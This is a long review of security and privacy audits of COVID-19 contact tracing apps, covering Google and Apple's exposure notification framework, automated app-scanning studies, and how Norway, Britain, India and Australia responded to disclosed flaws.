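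The change may well have made the estimates more accurate, but it shows how much a silent update could affect a public health app. Google published almost no information about such updates, and users could not refuse them. After discussions with Leith and Farrell, Google corrected the documentation to explain the single channel and how distance was calculated.

Adjusting the announced power for each phone model also weakened privacy. Phones broadcast this value in encrypted form, but anyone who had recorded an infected user's broadcasts could decrypt it once that user's key became public. An advisory on the security website Packet Storm lists four models, including the Pixel 3a, that each had a unique value. Someone trying to identify an infected person could therefore sometimes learn that person's phone model.

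### Following a phone when its codes changed

A phone using GAEN broadcast a rotating identifier together with a temporary Bluetooth address. The two were supposed to change at the same moment so that a nearby receiver could not link the new pair to the old one.

Vaudenay and Vuagnoux noticed that a phone's Bluetooth address and identifier sometimes changed at slightly different times. Suppose a phone broadcasts address A with identifier 1, then address B with identifier 1, and then address B with identifier 2. The middle message links the other two. A receiver that stays within range can repeat this linking at every change and follow the phone for much longer than the life of one identifier. They called the attack "Little Thumb", after the fairy-tale boy who marks his route with pebbles. They described it in July 2020, and Hackaday's *COVID Tracing Framework Privacy Busted By Bluetooth*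 (2020) dates their video demonstration to 2 September.

It is unclear how many phones had this fault. In July they wrote that a mismatched message "always" appeared, but in their 2022 article they wrote "sometimes". Leith and Farrell saw the address and identifier change together on their phones, as the specification required. Differences between phone models or software versions may explain this. The fault probably mattered most in crowds, because a receiver with only one phone nearby can guess, even without the fault, that the new codes belong to the same phone.

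Developers of GAEN apps could not fix this problem themselves, because GAEN controlled when both codes changed. The makers of the first British app could promise to fix a similar problem with its message counter.

### False warnings and the phone's clock

In an ordinary replay attack, someone records other people's identifiers and rebroadcasts them elsewhere. Under GAEN's two-hour limit, identifiers were usually too old to replay by the time health authorities published an infected person's keys, so the attacker had to guess who would test positive, perhaps by recording outside a test centre.

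In *On the Effectiveness of Time Travel to Inject COVID-19 Alerts*, Iovino, Vaudenay and Vuagnoux avoided the guesswork by changing the clock on the victim's phone. GAEN used that clock to check an identifier's age, and phones often accepted the time from a network without verifying its source. A phone set back a day would record an old identifier as current. After the clock returned to normal and the phone downloaded the published keys, GAEN found a match and the app warned the user.

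The first version of the attack took at least 15 minutes, because the apps warned people only after a contact of that length. GAEN scanned periodically for a few seconds and counted the time since its last scan as contact. Moving the clock forward made the phone scan again immediately, which reduced the attack to under 30 seconds. The team reduced it to less than one second with a fake mobile phone mast, which they tested inside a metal enclosure to avoid interfering with real networks.

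The attacks worked at least 80 per cent of the time, and the equipment for the Wi-Fi version cost as little as $10. The team triggered warnings in SwissCovid, Immuni, and the German, Belgian, and English and Welsh apps. They also demonstrated the problem to an Italian television journalist, who bought a new phone for the test on 16 October 2020. The phone displayed a warning about a contact dated 14 October, two days before the purchase.

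An attacker still had to be within Bluetooth range and control the time that the victim's phone received. The attack also required that the phone had not yet downloaded the relevant key, and the warning could take up to 12 hours to appear. The experiments show that an attacker could target a colleague or competitor. They are weaker evidence for the team's claim that the attack would work on a large scale, because it tested individual phones.

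Immuni's developers received a report on 24 September and replied that this was an attack on GAEN, which needed a change there rather than in their app. The Swiss centre accepted the risk. Google received a detailed report on 8 October and first wrote that the attack "might not be severe enough to qualify for a reward", but later offered $500.

Iovino and colleagues suggested that GAEN should stop when the phone's clock went backwards. This would prevent the false warning, but an attacker could then disable contact tracing by changing the time. They thought it would be better to make the clock more secure, but app developers could not do that either.

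The researchers found an easier attack that relied on health authorities publishing keys too soon. Of the 23 regions they checked, eight, including Italy, Spain and the Netherlands, published some keys that were still valid that day. Anyone could broadcast identifiers made from those keys without changing a phone's clock. Canada published keys that had only just expired, as did England and Wales, and GAEN still accepted them. Authorities could prevent the attack by waiting longer before publishing keys, and Switzerland appears to have filtered out keys that were still usable.

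Checking location is another possible defence, because a phone in Geneva can't have been near one in Zurich at the same moment. *Replay (Far) Away* (Ellis, Wen and colleagues, 2022) attributes long-distance replay to GAEN's lack of location information and proposes a fix. The Swiss centre had suggested a similar one in June 2020, in which phones would mix a rough location code into their identifiers so that a copied signal would not match in another area. NCSC's *Replay Attacks* (2020) explains that the idea met resistance because the app would have needed access to location data. Google and Apple could have added it inside GAEN without a separate permission, but the centre noted that the decision was theirs.

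### Other apps that could listen

Swiss officials thought many attacks unlikely because the attacker had to be near the victim and would probably be in Switzerland, where the police could act. Dehaye and Reardon objected that an attacker abroad could use phones already in the right places. Many ordinary apps contain code from advertising or location companies, and an app with permission to use Bluetooth can record signals from nearby phones. Citing their work, *The Dark Side of SwissCovid* says such code could also rebroadcast identifiers and cause false warnings without the phone's owner knowing.

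A company with this code in a popular app could record where and when its users' phones received each identifier. When an infected person's keys became public, the company could work out where that person had been, even if they had never installed its app. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux added that such an app could estimate the infection risk of its own users, including those who had chosen not to use SwissCovid. These warnings do not show that any company did either of these things.

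In June 2020 the NCSC wrote that recent iPhones replaced the identifiers with zeros when another app tried to read them, while Android let other apps read them. It wanted Google to copy Apple. This change would have removed the cheapest way to collect identifiers, but shops and Wi-Fi operators could still have collected them with their own Bluetooth receivers.

### What Android phones sent to Google

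On 18 July 2020 Leith and Farrell published a separate test of nine European GAEN apps. They connected a modified Android phone to the internet through a laptop that decrypted and recorded its traffic. To measure the least data a user could share, they turned off every other Google app and setting they could find.

The German, Swiss, Austrian and Italian apps protected privacy very well, but Google Play Services, which contained GAEN, did not. Leith and Farrell (2020), in *Contact Tracing App Privacy*, report that Google Play Services contacted Google about every 20 minutes. Over a day, it sent the phone number, the user's email address, and the serial numbers of the phone and SIM card. Each connection also revealed the phone's IP address, and therefore its rough location.

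Google replied that collecting such data was "an industry practice" and that users could turn off part of it. Turning off the "Usage & diagnostics" setting stopped the reports about GAEN, but the phone still contacted Google about every 25 minutes and sent identifying details. Google confirmed that users could avoid this only by disabling Google Play Services, which would also disable contact tracing.

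Most of this traffic was not specific to contact tracing, and ordinary Android phones were already sending it, so installing a GAEN app changed little for their users. But people who had removed Google's software would have had to restore it to use the app. Leith and Farrell also objected that governments were urging whole populations to use apps that required this data collection, which many users probably did not know about.

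Health authorities had generally published privacy assessments of their apps, but none existed for GAEN. When Leith and Farrell reported problems in the Irish app, including an unnecessary connection to Google, the health service agreed to work on them. Leith and Farrell also asked Google for a "quiet mode" that would let users stop the data sharing, and recommended that GAEN face the same public scrutiny as the apps.

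### Contact data in the system log

Joel Reardon, Dehaye's co-author, also co-founded AppCensus, a company that tests apps for privacy problems. Under a contract with the US Department of Homeland Security, AppCensus found that Android wrote contact tracing data to the phone's system log, which developers use to diagnose faults.

The log contained every identifier that the phone broadcast or received, along with the temporary Bluetooth addresses of nearby phones. Apps from Google's store could not normally read it, but many apps preinstalled by manufacturers could. AppCensus' *Why Google Should Stop Logging Contact-Tracing Data* reports 54 such apps on a Xiaomi Redmi Note 9 and 89 on a Samsung Galaxy A11. Some manufacturers also collected logs to investigate crashes.

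A company with a user's log could compare the identifiers with the published keys and learn whether that person had reported an infection or met someone who had. With logs from many users, it could work out who had met whom. The Bluetooth addresses increased the risk, because other companies already kept databases of where they had seen such addresses. iPhone users were also at risk if a nearby Android phone logged their signals. AppCensus found no similar logging on iPhones and no evidence that anyone had used the data.

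Reardon reported the problem to Google on 19 February 2021. On 25 February Android's director of privacy engineering replied that only privileged apps could read the log, which was true but did not address the concern about preinstalled apps. On 12 March Google's security team replied that the flaw "might not be severe enough to qualify for a reward", almost the same wording it had used about the clock attack. Four days later Google refused payment in an automated email and left the team to decide whether to change anything.

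AppCensus published its findings on 27 April, 67 days after the report. The Markup's *Google Promised Its Contact Tracing App Was Completely Private—But It Wasn’t* (2021) appeared the same day and quotes Reardon as saying that Google could fix the problem by deleting one line of code. Google told The Markup that it had "immediately started rolling out a fix", that the rollout had begun several weeks earlier, and that it would be complete within days. AppCensus's other co-founder, Serge Egelman, said Google had dismissed the problem until the journalists called.

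Google may have started the update before the journalists called, but "immediately" is hard to believe, because on 16 March it had not yet decided whether to make a change. A public list of updates would have shown when the update started. The update could not remove data from logs that companies had already collected, so AppCensus asked those companies to delete the data.

Exploit Intel's *CVE-2021-31815* lists the problem's severity score in the public catalogue of flaws as a low 3.3 out of 10, partly because an attacker needs software on the phone. The score describes the danger to a single phone and leaves out the main privacy risk, which came from combining logs from many phones.

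### Who could make Google and Apple act

App developers could fix faults in their own code, and health authorities could delay publishing keys, but fixing most of the flaws these experiments found required a change by Google or Apple.

| Problem | Who could fix it | Known response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Address and identifier changing at different times | Google and Apple | Vaudenay and Vuagnoux still listed it in 2022 |
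| False warnings through a changed clock | Google and Apple | Google offered $500; the researchers still listed the attack in 2022 |
| Other apps reading identifiers | Google and Apple | Apple hid them; Google had not by June 2020 |
| Valid keys on public lists | Health authorities | Switzerland filtered them; eight other regions published some |
| Identifying data sent to Google | Google | Google offered no complete opt-out |
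| Contact data in Android's log | Google | Google began an update in spring 2021 |

Governments had a weak bargaining position because they needed Google and Apple's help to run an app in the background without draining the battery. The companies offered that help only for decentralised apps. Most European governments accepted this condition, but France kept its centralised app, so the campaign group Liberties slightly overstates the effect when it writes that the companies' condition "effectively killed off" governments' plans for central servers. Switzerland had a law requiring public code but exempted GAEN instead of delaying its app.

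Researchers could pressure the companies mainly through publicity. Google's bug bounty gave them a place to report flaws, but Google decided which ones deserved a reward or a fix. Press coverage of the log finding at least made Google explain publicly what it was doing. Legal action was also possible. Knobbe Martens' *Class Action Against Google Over COVID-19 Contact Tracking App* reports that users sued over the log on the day the finding became public. An update was already under way by then, so the lawsuit could not have caused it.

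Ireland's approach was probably the best model for other governments. Its health service used its relationship with Google to get independent researchers access to GAEN, and their measurements led Google to correct its documentation. But the access did not include the source code, so the researchers had to infer from radio signals and log entries what Google's engineers could have looked up.

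## Automated surveys of many apps

An expert can spend days taking one app apart by hand. Scanning programs are much faster, so four academic studies used them to compare dozens of Android apps. The studies found some real faults, but several of their most alarming percentages mean less than they seem to.

### How a static scan works

A static scan examines a program without running it. An Android app comes as a single package file. The scanner unpacks the file, decompiles the program and reads the manifest, which lists the app's settings and the permissions it requests.

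An automated scanner searches an app for known weak patterns, such as an outdated encryption method, a password written into the code, or a setting that lets someone with a cable copy the app's data. At least three of the four studies used a free tool called MobSF for this.

Another kind of search traces where personal data can go. The tool FlowDroid has a list of "sources", which are functions that return sensitive data such as the phone's location, and a list of "sinks", which are functions through which data might escape, such as those that write to a log. It reports a possible leak if it finds a path through the code from a source to a sink.

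A match may not be an exploitable flaw, because scanners match patterns without accounting for the code's purpose. Sun, Tyson and colleagues (2020) give several examples in *Vetting Security and Privacy of Global COVID-19 Contact Tracing Applications*. MobSF flagged every fixed piece of text in COVIDSafe as a possible stored secret, including the names of encryption algorithms. Malaysia's MySejahtera triggered a warning about weak cryptography because it used MD5, an old scrambling function, to check that a connection was valid. MD5 is a poor choice for protecting secrets, but this use of it does not show that an attacker could read anyone's health data.

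The team checked FlowDroid's results by hand and rejected 60 of 371 paths (16 per cent), but it probably should have rejected more. The paper warns that some apps sent the user's location by text message, citing Israel's Hamagen, where location data reached a function called Handler.sendMessage. In Android, that function passes messages between parts of the same program and does not send text messages.

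### COVIDGuardian

Sun's team chose apps from Google Play, nearly all with at least 10,000 downloads. The team ran MobSF and FlowDroid on the apps, submitted them to a service that combines more than 70 antivirus scanners, and reviewed the results manually. The first version of the paper covered 34 apps. The final version, *An Empirical Assessment of Global COVID-19 Contact Tracing Applications*, covers 40 and calls the team's tool COVIDGuardian.

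According to Queen Mary University of London's (2021) summary of the final results, 29 of the 40 apps (72.5 per cent) contained at least one insecure cryptographic algorithm. Three quarters contained a tracker, code that sends data about users to a third party such as Facebook Analytics or Google Firebase. One app, Kyrgyzstan's Stop COVID-19 KG, contained malware.

The cryptography figure is less reliable than its precision suggests. In the first version, more than 90 per cent of the 34 apps, or at least 31, used a deprecated algorithm. The later version covered six more apps but counted only 29 that did, so the team must also have replaced some apps, scanned newer versions or changed what it counted. The first sample also included apps that, judging by their names, did no contact tracing, such as the West Bengal Emergency Fund.

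Some individual findings were more useful than the totals. A Vietnamese app's code contained its database password, and an Indian travel pass app's code contained its encryption key. Anyone who decompiled the apps could read the password and the key.

The team sent its results to the developers on 23 May 2020 and later scanned the apps again. By 1 July, Singapore's TraceTogether, Vietnam's Bluezone and Catalonia's STOP COVID19 CAT had fixed all the potential leaks the team had reported. MySejahtera had removed its trackers, and an American app called Contact Tracer was no longer in the store. The new scan does not show whether Bluezone had fixed the problem Privacy International had reported, because it looked for leaks inside the app's code and did not test whether the identifier the app broadcast over Bluetooth ever changed.

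### Twenty-four American apps

*A Security & Privacy Analysis of US-based Contact Tracing Apps* (Mitra, 2022) examined 24 GAEN apps from US states and territories, downloaded between October 2021 and March 2022. Mitra scanned them with MobSF, traced data flows to check the scanner's warnings, and compared the results with each app's privacy policy. Mitra found that every app had at least one feature that contradicted its own policy, which was enough to count as a violation.

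The most common violation Mitra reports is collecting location, in 20 apps. These apps did not ask for location themselves but included a library called TwilightManager, which uses the phone's location to calculate when to switch to a dark screen. Android gives location data only to apps with a location permission, and Mitra's list of the permissions these apps declared does not include one, so the library almost certainly could not read anyone's location.

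Without that finding, 22 of the 24 apps still have at least one violation, though some of those are doubtful too. Mitra counted a violation against 13 apps for communicating with servers outside the United States, but only two of their policies had promised to use American servers. A static scan also finds addresses in the code without showing that the app ever contacts them. Mitra tried MobSF's dynamic analyser, which tests a running program, but it failed on these apps.

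Mitra also reports that 22 apps used a predictable random number generator, and warns that attackers could guess the apps' identifiers and create fake exposure records. But in a GAEN app, Google's software generates the identifiers. In one MobSF report excerpted in the paper, the weak generator is in Matomo, a library that collects usage statistics, where predictable numbers would not help anyone forge a contact.

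Two findings are more serious, if correct: nine apps kept data in storage that other apps could read, and six used a weak mode of encryption. A state health department could quickly check both against its own source code.

### Watching the European apps run

Kouliaridis, Kambourakis and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting contact tracing apps in the Android platform*, studied all 26 official Android apps that European countries had released by early 2021. They checked whether the apps had only the functions they needed and were free of known weaknesses. They scanned each app's code and also ran the app with inserted probes that recorded which parts of the program it used and its network traffic.

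Recording an app's traffic helps with the problem in the American study, because it shows which addresses the app actually contacts. It has the opposite weakness of missing any function that nobody triggers during the test, so using both methods covers more than either alone.

Kouliaridis and colleagues concluded that the apps were well engineered overall but had weaknesses and misconfigurations that could put users at risk. Their verdict was much milder than Mitra's, although many of the European apps also relied on GAEN. Much of the difference probably comes from Mitra's rule that a single contradiction is enough to fail an app.

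### Checks written for contact tracing

General scanners look for faults that could occur in any app. Researchers at Edinburgh wrote a tool called MonSTER to check whether contact tracing apps did their particular job. In *Checking Contact Tracing App Implementations with Bespoke Static Analysis*, Flood, Chan and colleagues (2022) applied it to 12 apps that used GAEN. They tested versions from the summer of 2020 and from August 2021. Two of the apps had not been updated in between.

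MonSTER reduces a program to the order in which it can call certain functions. Each function of interest becomes a symbol, every other function becomes 1, and a small multiplication table defines what a sequence amounts to. One rule, for example, is that an app should check whether contact tracing is already running before starting it. The table therefore includes

enabled × start = enabled-then-start

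Unrelated steps in between count as 1, so they do not change the product. The tool computes the products for the paths through the program, including those where the user closes and reopens the app. If "enabled-then-start" is among the results, the app contains the pattern.

The other checks covered how the app registered for exposure messages, handled keys, notified users and updated its screen. Latvia's Apturi Covid and Austria's Stopp Corona failed the screen update check. A user could turn on contact tracing, close the app and turn tracing off in the phone's settings. When the user reopened the app, it still showed tracing as active because it updated that part of the screen only when it first started.

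The team reported the fault to both developers. Latvia's developer promised to fix it, and Austria's did not reply. A year later both apps failed the same check, even though their MobSF scores, which run from 0 to 100, had risen sharply.

| App | MobSF score, 2020 | MobSF score, 2021 | Showed tracing status correctly in MonSTER's check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apturi Covid, Latvia | 65 | 80 | No, both years |
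| Stopp Corona, Austria | 35 | 75 | No, both years |
| SwissCovid, Switzerland | 45 | 65 | Yes, both years |
| NHS Test & Trace, England and Wales | 60 | 40 | Yes, both years |
| Corona-Warn-App, Germany | 50 | 30 | Yes, both years |

The general score is a poor guide even to what it is supposed to cover. Croatia's app scored a perfect 100 in 2021 despite containing two tracking libraries, while SwissCovid contained none and scored 65.

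Flood and colleagues are also too optimistic about the trend. They write that most apps improved, partly by reducing the number of components that other apps can call, but in their own figures this number rose in eight of the ten updated apps and fell in only one.

MonSTER also has limits. Croatia's app failed the check on exposure messages because it registered for them in a different way from the one Google documents, which does not mean that the app missed any messages. The tool could not analyse TypeScript code. By 2021, the German app had grown to about seven times its earlier size and used libraries that blocked two of the five checks.

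Manual testing revealed a fault that MonSTER had missed. The German, Irish and Scottish apps passed the screen check, but they could still show contact tracing as active when the phone had switched off a service that GAEN needed, such as Bluetooth. The German and Scottish apps sent a notification when this happened, but the team found it unreliable and easy to dismiss.

### How COVIDSafe came to be called the safest

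The University of Adelaide announced the results of the 34-app survey on 1 July 2020 in *Australia's COVIDSafe app among safest in the world*. Damith Ranasinghe, one of the researchers, called COVIDSafe "one of the safest, if not the safest tracing app" and said that everyone in Australia should use it. Twelve days earlier, Mussared and Tiu had published the details of the silent-pairing flaw, which let a stranger nearby obtain permanent identifiers from an Android phone running the app.

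The survey scanned version 1.0.11 of COVIDSafe, downloaded by 1 May. The pairing flaw affected every Android version up to 1.0.17, so the scanned copy contained it.

The scan could not have found the flaw because none of its categories (unsafe settings, weak cryptography, stored secrets, trackers, data leaks and malware) covered how the app handled Bluetooth connections. The permanent identifiers left the phone through Android's own pairing procedure, so the app's code contained no path for FlowDroid to trace. The paper by Sun and colleagues mentions the flaw but cites Mussared and McMurtry for it.

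The developers had fixed the flaw in May, and the university's team had also looked at a newer version of the app. People who took Ranasinghe's advice and installed the app in July were safe from this attack. They were probably still exposed to the other flaw, which revealed a phone's permanent Bluetooth address and became public only in September.

The praise is also hard to reconcile with the team's own paper. Besides running the scan, the researchers assessed by hand how well ten contact tracing systems resisted four kinds of privacy attack. They rated COVIDSafe at risk from three of the four. They rated five of the other nine systems at risk from only two, and none at risk from all four. The announcement seems to have been based mainly on how much COVIDSafe had improved since its release. That improvement is a reason to credit its developers, but not to rank the app above others that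 nobody had examined as closely.

The demonstrated attack is far better evidence about the safety of COVIDSafe's Bluetooth connections than the survey is, because a clean scan shows only that an app lacks the patterns the scanner checks for.

### Reading the percentages

Reporting the percentage of apps flagged by a scan gives every match the same weight, so an outdated function in an unused library counts as much as an exposed password. These scans also did not test servers, so they may have missed the worst faults. Qatar's EHTERAZ could have passed every check of its code despite the flaw in its server.

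The apps in a survey are not always independent. Ten of Mitra's 24 apps have version names beginning with "minted" and very similar package names, which suggests that they came from one template. A single weakness in such a template would add ten apps to the number counted as vulnerable, although one fix might repair them all.

Scanning is much better suited to tracking specific faults over time. Once someone has written a rule, anyone can run it on every new release of every app with little effort. The Edinburgh team's second round found a broken promise in Latvia that a one-off audit would have missed. Users and health authorities would have learned more from a public list of each app's confirmed faults, updated with every release, than from the share of apps that used MD5.

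## What the audits changed and what they missed

Government and company responses to the audits ranged from a same-day fix to a flat denial. The best-known cases follow.

| App or software | What the auditors had | Problem | Reported | Fixed | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EHTERAZ, Qatar | Released app and server replies | Strangers could fetch personal details | 21 May 2020 | 22 to 24 May 2020 | Quick fix |
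| TraceTogether, Singapore | Public code | Identifiers that did not expire | 30 April 2020 | 30 April 2020, in the public code | Quick fix |
| COVIDSafe, Australia | Decompiled app | Identifiers that did not expire | 27 April 2020 | 14 May 2020 | Slow fix |
| COVIDSafe, Australia | Decompiled app | Silent Bluetooth pairing | 5 May 2020 | 26 May 2020 | Slow fix, announced without naming the flaw |
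| Corona-Warn-App, Germany | Public server code | Server ran commands sent by strangers | 21 October 2020 | 27 October 2020 | Quick fix |
| SwissCovid, Switzerland | Public keys | Keys with future dates | By 17 July 2020 | 17 July 2020 | Quick fix |
| SwissCovid, Switzerland | Public code and documents | False warnings and tracking | 5 June 2020 | Not fixed | Accepted risk |
| GAEN, Google and Apple | Phones and radio equipment | False warnings through a changed clock | 8 October 2020, to Google | Still listed in 2022 | $500 reward, no known fix |
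| GAEN on Android | Phones and their system logs | Contact data in the log | 19 February 2021 | Update began in spring 2021 | Slow fix |
| COVID-19 Gov PK, Pakistan | Released app | Exact positions of infected people | June 2020 | No fix announced | Denial |
| LeaveHomeSafe, Hong Kong | Released app, partly usable | Weak certificate checks | 2022 | No fix announced | Denial |
| Aarogya Setu, India | Released app | Infection counts for any chosen place | May 2020 | Unknown | Denial, then partial opening |
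| First NHS app, UK | Public app code | Seven problems, including weak registration | 12 May 2020 | Design dropped on 18 June 2020 | Admission, then redesign |
| Smittestopp, Norway | Source code, for appointed experts | Permanent identifiers and central location data | 9 April 2020 | App stopped in June 2020 | Withdrawal |

The quick fixes were all for mistakes that an operator could correct in its own code or on its own server without changing the app's purpose. Qatar's interior ministry repaired its server faster than Australia's elected government repaired either COVIDSafe bug, so a government's openness to criticism doesn't explain why some problems were fixed quickly and others weren't. Operators usually accepted the risk when a problem came from the design, especially where only Google or Apple could change it.

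The table can't be used to calculate a success rate, because it contains the cases that became famous. The Daily Swig reports that the World Health Organization's disclosure scheme for its own mobile app led to seven patched vulnerabilities, but doesn't describe them. Many other quick repairs probably never became public, and neither did the reports of researchers who got no answer and gave up, so it is hard to say whether the famous cases make governments look better or worse than they were.

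### Who stopped Norway's app

Norway's Smittestopp is the clearest case of a government withdrawing an app after criticism. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health ran it, and the research laboratory Simula built it. The app recorded each user's location and Bluetooth contacts and uploaded both to a central server, to trace contacts and to study how the population moved. An expert group, the data protection authority and Amnesty International all objected, but their influence differed greatly.

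The health ministry appointed the expert group, Ekspertgruppen for kodegjennomgang, on 4 April 2020. None of its members had ties to the ministry, the institute or Simula. They started reading the code the next day and reported four days later, in *Foreløpig rapport for kodegjennomgang av løsning for digital smittesporing av koronaviruset* (2020). They had the code of both phone apps and of the finished parts of the server, but not the cloud service's full settings or the live system. The controls on who could see the data did not exist yet. The group found that phones identified themselves to each other with permanent codes. It considered a trial in two municipalities reasonable, but found it hard to recommend a national launch.

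The institute launched the app nationally a week later anyway. The app offered warnings only in three test municipalities but collected data from users everywhere. On 18 May the group's final report concluded that the app handled neither security nor privacy responsibly. Arvesen (2020), a member of the group, recounts in the talk *The Norwegian Blue* that the institute disagreed and that Simula publicly dismissed the recommendations as personal political opinions. Simula had made some changes during the review, but the experts could not force a change to the design.

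The data protection authority could. On 8 May it had warned the institute of fundamental gaps in its records and risk analysis, and on 19 May it asked for evidence that the app was useful. On 12 June it gave notice of a temporary ban. Datatilsynet's *Varsel om vedtak om midlertidig forbud mot å behandle personopplysninger* (2020), the notice itself, argues that the app's benefits no longer justified the intrusion:

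- Only 592,924 people were actively using the app, just under 14 per cent of the population over 16.
- An estimated 50 to 550 people in the whole country were infected.
- The institute had been able to compare the app's results with manual tracing for only 28 people.
- The system for analysing population movements was not ready, although the app had been collecting the data for nearly two months.
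- The institute had not shown that tracing contacts required location data, and at least 13 EU countries had developed apps that used only Bluetooth.

The authority had not yet assessed the app's technical security, so the ban did not depend on any particular flaw. But the notice quotes the expert group at length. It cites, for example, the group's estimate that contact tracing needed well over half the population to take part, while research might need only 10 per cent. Users could therefore choose one purpose without undermining the other.

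Amnesty joined the dispute late. It examined the released app in the last week of May and wrote to the justice minister on 2 June, with a copy to the authority. *Concerns regarding the Government of Norway's Smittestopp app* (Amnesty International, 2020), as the letter is titled, describes the location uploads and permanent identifiers that the experts had reported in April. Amnesty International later announced that Norway had halted the app "after Amnesty shared its findings". That order of events is correct, but the authority had begun asking questions more than three weeks before the letter, and its notice does not mention Amnesty. The letter may still have influenced the institute, which stopped the app on 15 June, eight days before its deadline to reply. Heum (2021), in *Stupid, Evil, or Both?*, writes that the letter set off the biggest media storm up to then.

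The institute never accepted the authority's reasoning. Gun Peggy Knudsen, who was responsible for the app there, argued in Science Norway's *Norway's coronavirus tracing app halted by Data Protection Authority* that low infection rates were an odd reason to stop, because an app switched on after an outbreak begins has no record of earlier contacts. This is a good answer to the point about infection rates, but a weaker one to the objection that the app was collecting everyone's movements before the institute could use them.

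The formal ban followed on 6 July, and the health minister abandoned the app on 28 September. Big Data & Society (2020) puts the write-off at 40 million kroner. A replacement based on GAEN came out in December, after a more open development process. The law review article *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem* (2021) calls the new app "harmless, but probably useless". Heum considers it a relative success because nearly 5,000 people had used it to report an infection.

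### Why Britain changed its design

The British government dropped its centralised design on 18 June 2020, five weeks after Culnane and Teague reported seven problems. The security criticism was probably not the main reason.

Three days before the announcement, the head of NHSX and a senior official at NHS Test and Trace explained the problem in an internal memo. Gould and Bailie (2020), in *NHS COVID 19 App*, reported that in extensive field trials the centralised app had detected only a small proportion of contacts on Apple phones, while a version using GAEN had detected almost all of them. The Independent gives the figures that officials released:

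| Version | Contacts detected on iPhones | Contacts detected on Android phones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centralised NHS app | 4% | 75% |
| Version using GAEN | 99% | 99% |

The app missed 96 per cent of contacts on iPhones. According to Press Association's *Covid-19 contact tracing app switched to Apple-Google model* (2020), the cause was Apple's limits on Bluetooth use by ordinary apps, which the health secretary called a "technical barrier". The app would have needed a new design even if it had been perfectly secure, but the NCSC had already promised to repair most of the seven security problems within the old design.

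Gould and Bailie thought neither the NHS app nor the GAEN version was ready for national use. OnTheWight's *Official* reports that Dido Harding, who ran Test and Trace, said the NHS app was better at calculating distance. Just before the switch to GAEN, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2020) described disputes between agencies and a glitchy trial.

Some reports gave privacy as another reason for the change, but with little discussion of the actual risks, according to SCL's *The NHS contact tracing app*. Privacy may have mattered more through its effect on Google and Apple. *Contact Tracing Tech Across the Data Life Cycle* (2021), an article in Ethos, a journal of Singapore's Civil Service College, says the two companies refused to support centralised apps because of privacy concerns. If that is right, the academics who argued for decentralised apps in April 2020 may have influenced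 Britain's choice more than the people who audited its code in May.

The developers replaced much of the criticised system before the national launch instead of repairing it. The Daily Swig reports that GCHQ, the intelligence agency to which the NCSC belongs, nevertheless said they had fixed all the security and privacy issues by then.

### India's partial opening

Aarogya Setu told its users how many people within a limited radius were infected. Baptiste Robert found a way to get this count for any place. By combining two flaws, he could learn how many people were infected inside the prime minister's office. Where few people live or work, such a count could reveal whether a particular person was infected.

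The government at first rejected Robert's findings, then published source code and opened a bounty. The Daily Swig, however, reports that the government published the code instead of starting the bounty Robert had asked for. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, noted complaints that the published code did not match the app people could download. In 2021 the government still had not published everything.

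Outsiders could have tested whether the published code matched the released app by building the app from that code and comparing the two versions. This is a useful first check when any government publishes code under pressure.

### Whether publicity drove users away

Officials had reason to fear that published flaws would put people off apps that needed many users. The best figures are from Norway, where Smittestopp went from about 900,000 active users at the end of April 2020 to 750,000 by mid-May, according to Privacy International's *Experts find privacy and security issues in Norwegian contact tracing app*. By 3 June it had about 593,000.

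Heum thinks it fair to blame the decline on the many critical press articles and the authorities' failure to answer people's worries. That is plausible, but the app also drained batteries so badly that this became a standing joke, and *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem* lists technical faults alongside privacy among the causes. The timing gives little evidence that the expert report did much damage, because the app lost roughly 10,000 users a day in the two weeks before the final report and about 8,000 a day in the weeks after. But criticism began at launch, so there is no earlier period without it for comparison.

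In Australia, just over six million people registered for COVIDSafe in its first month, while volunteers were publishing its flaws. The Department of Health counted 7.2 million registrations by mid-November. These figures don't include people who deleted the app or stopped using it, and nobody can know how many more would have registered without the criticism.

Surveys the department cites suggest that privacy worries kept some people, especially younger ones, from using the app. But one study found that people accepted COVIDSafe partly because they thought it was less risky and collected less sensitive data than Google and Apple's system. In fact, COVIDSafe gave the government more sensitive data, since only it uploaded infected users' contact records. So the technical audits probably had little influence on how the public saw the risks.

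The broadest evidence comes from *Lessons from the App Store* (2023), a review of 34 countries by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. It found that people's acceptance of the apps depended on whether they trusted the apps to work and governments to protect their rights. It could not establish how the apps' technical features or governments' policies affected the number of users. Both the fear that audits reduced uptake and the hope that openness increased it therefore remain unproven.

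### Whether attackers used the published flaws

No published account of these audits confirms that an attacker used a flaw after a researcher revealed it, but hardly anyone could have noticed such an attack.

The closest thing to an official count comes from Australia's privacy commissioner, who received 11 enquiries about COVIDSafe between 16 May and 15 November 2020, but no complaints or data breach notifications. The count began two days after the bug that kept identifiers from expiring was fixed, so it misses the whole period when that bug was open, and it covers only ten days of the silent-pairing flaw. A stalker who followed someone's phone with a Bluetooth receiver would have left no trace on the government's server, and the victim would not have known to complain.

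The misuse that came to light mostly involved organisations that already had the data or could demand it, and so did not need to exploit a software flaw. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists police investigations in Singapore and Germany that used contact tracing data, and an American case in which data was sold to third parties for commercial purposes. The German case concerned Luca, a privately developed check-in app, not the Corona-Warn-App.

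### Whether the apps worked

A contact tracing app can pass a security audit and still fail to find people who were exposed to the virus. In COVIDSafe's first weeks, its flaws received far more attention than whether it would find such people, and it performed poorly at that task.

By 15 May 2021, 779 infected people had uploaded their records. The system identified 2,827 potential close contacts, but manual tracers had already found many of them. New South Wales, the state that reported the most success, used the data to identify 81 close contacts, 17 of whom tracers had missed. In another case, the data revealed an unrecognised date of exposure at a club, which led tracers to another 544 people, two of whom tested positive.

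RMIT's *Why did this $21 million COVID-tracing app fail?* (2022) also counts two positive cases that manual tracing had missed. It quotes an independent evaluation that described the app as extra work for tracers "without delivering any added value". The government shut COVIDSafe down in August 2022.

The health department attributed the small numbers to Australia's success in suppressing the virus, which left the app little to do. This explains a lot but not everything, since in the state of Victoria more than 1,800 infected people told tracers they had the app and only 649 uploaded their data. Tracers sometimes skipped the upload for people already in quarantine, which accounts for part of the gap. The department also claimed every case found through the app had prevented a further outbreak, but gave no evidence.

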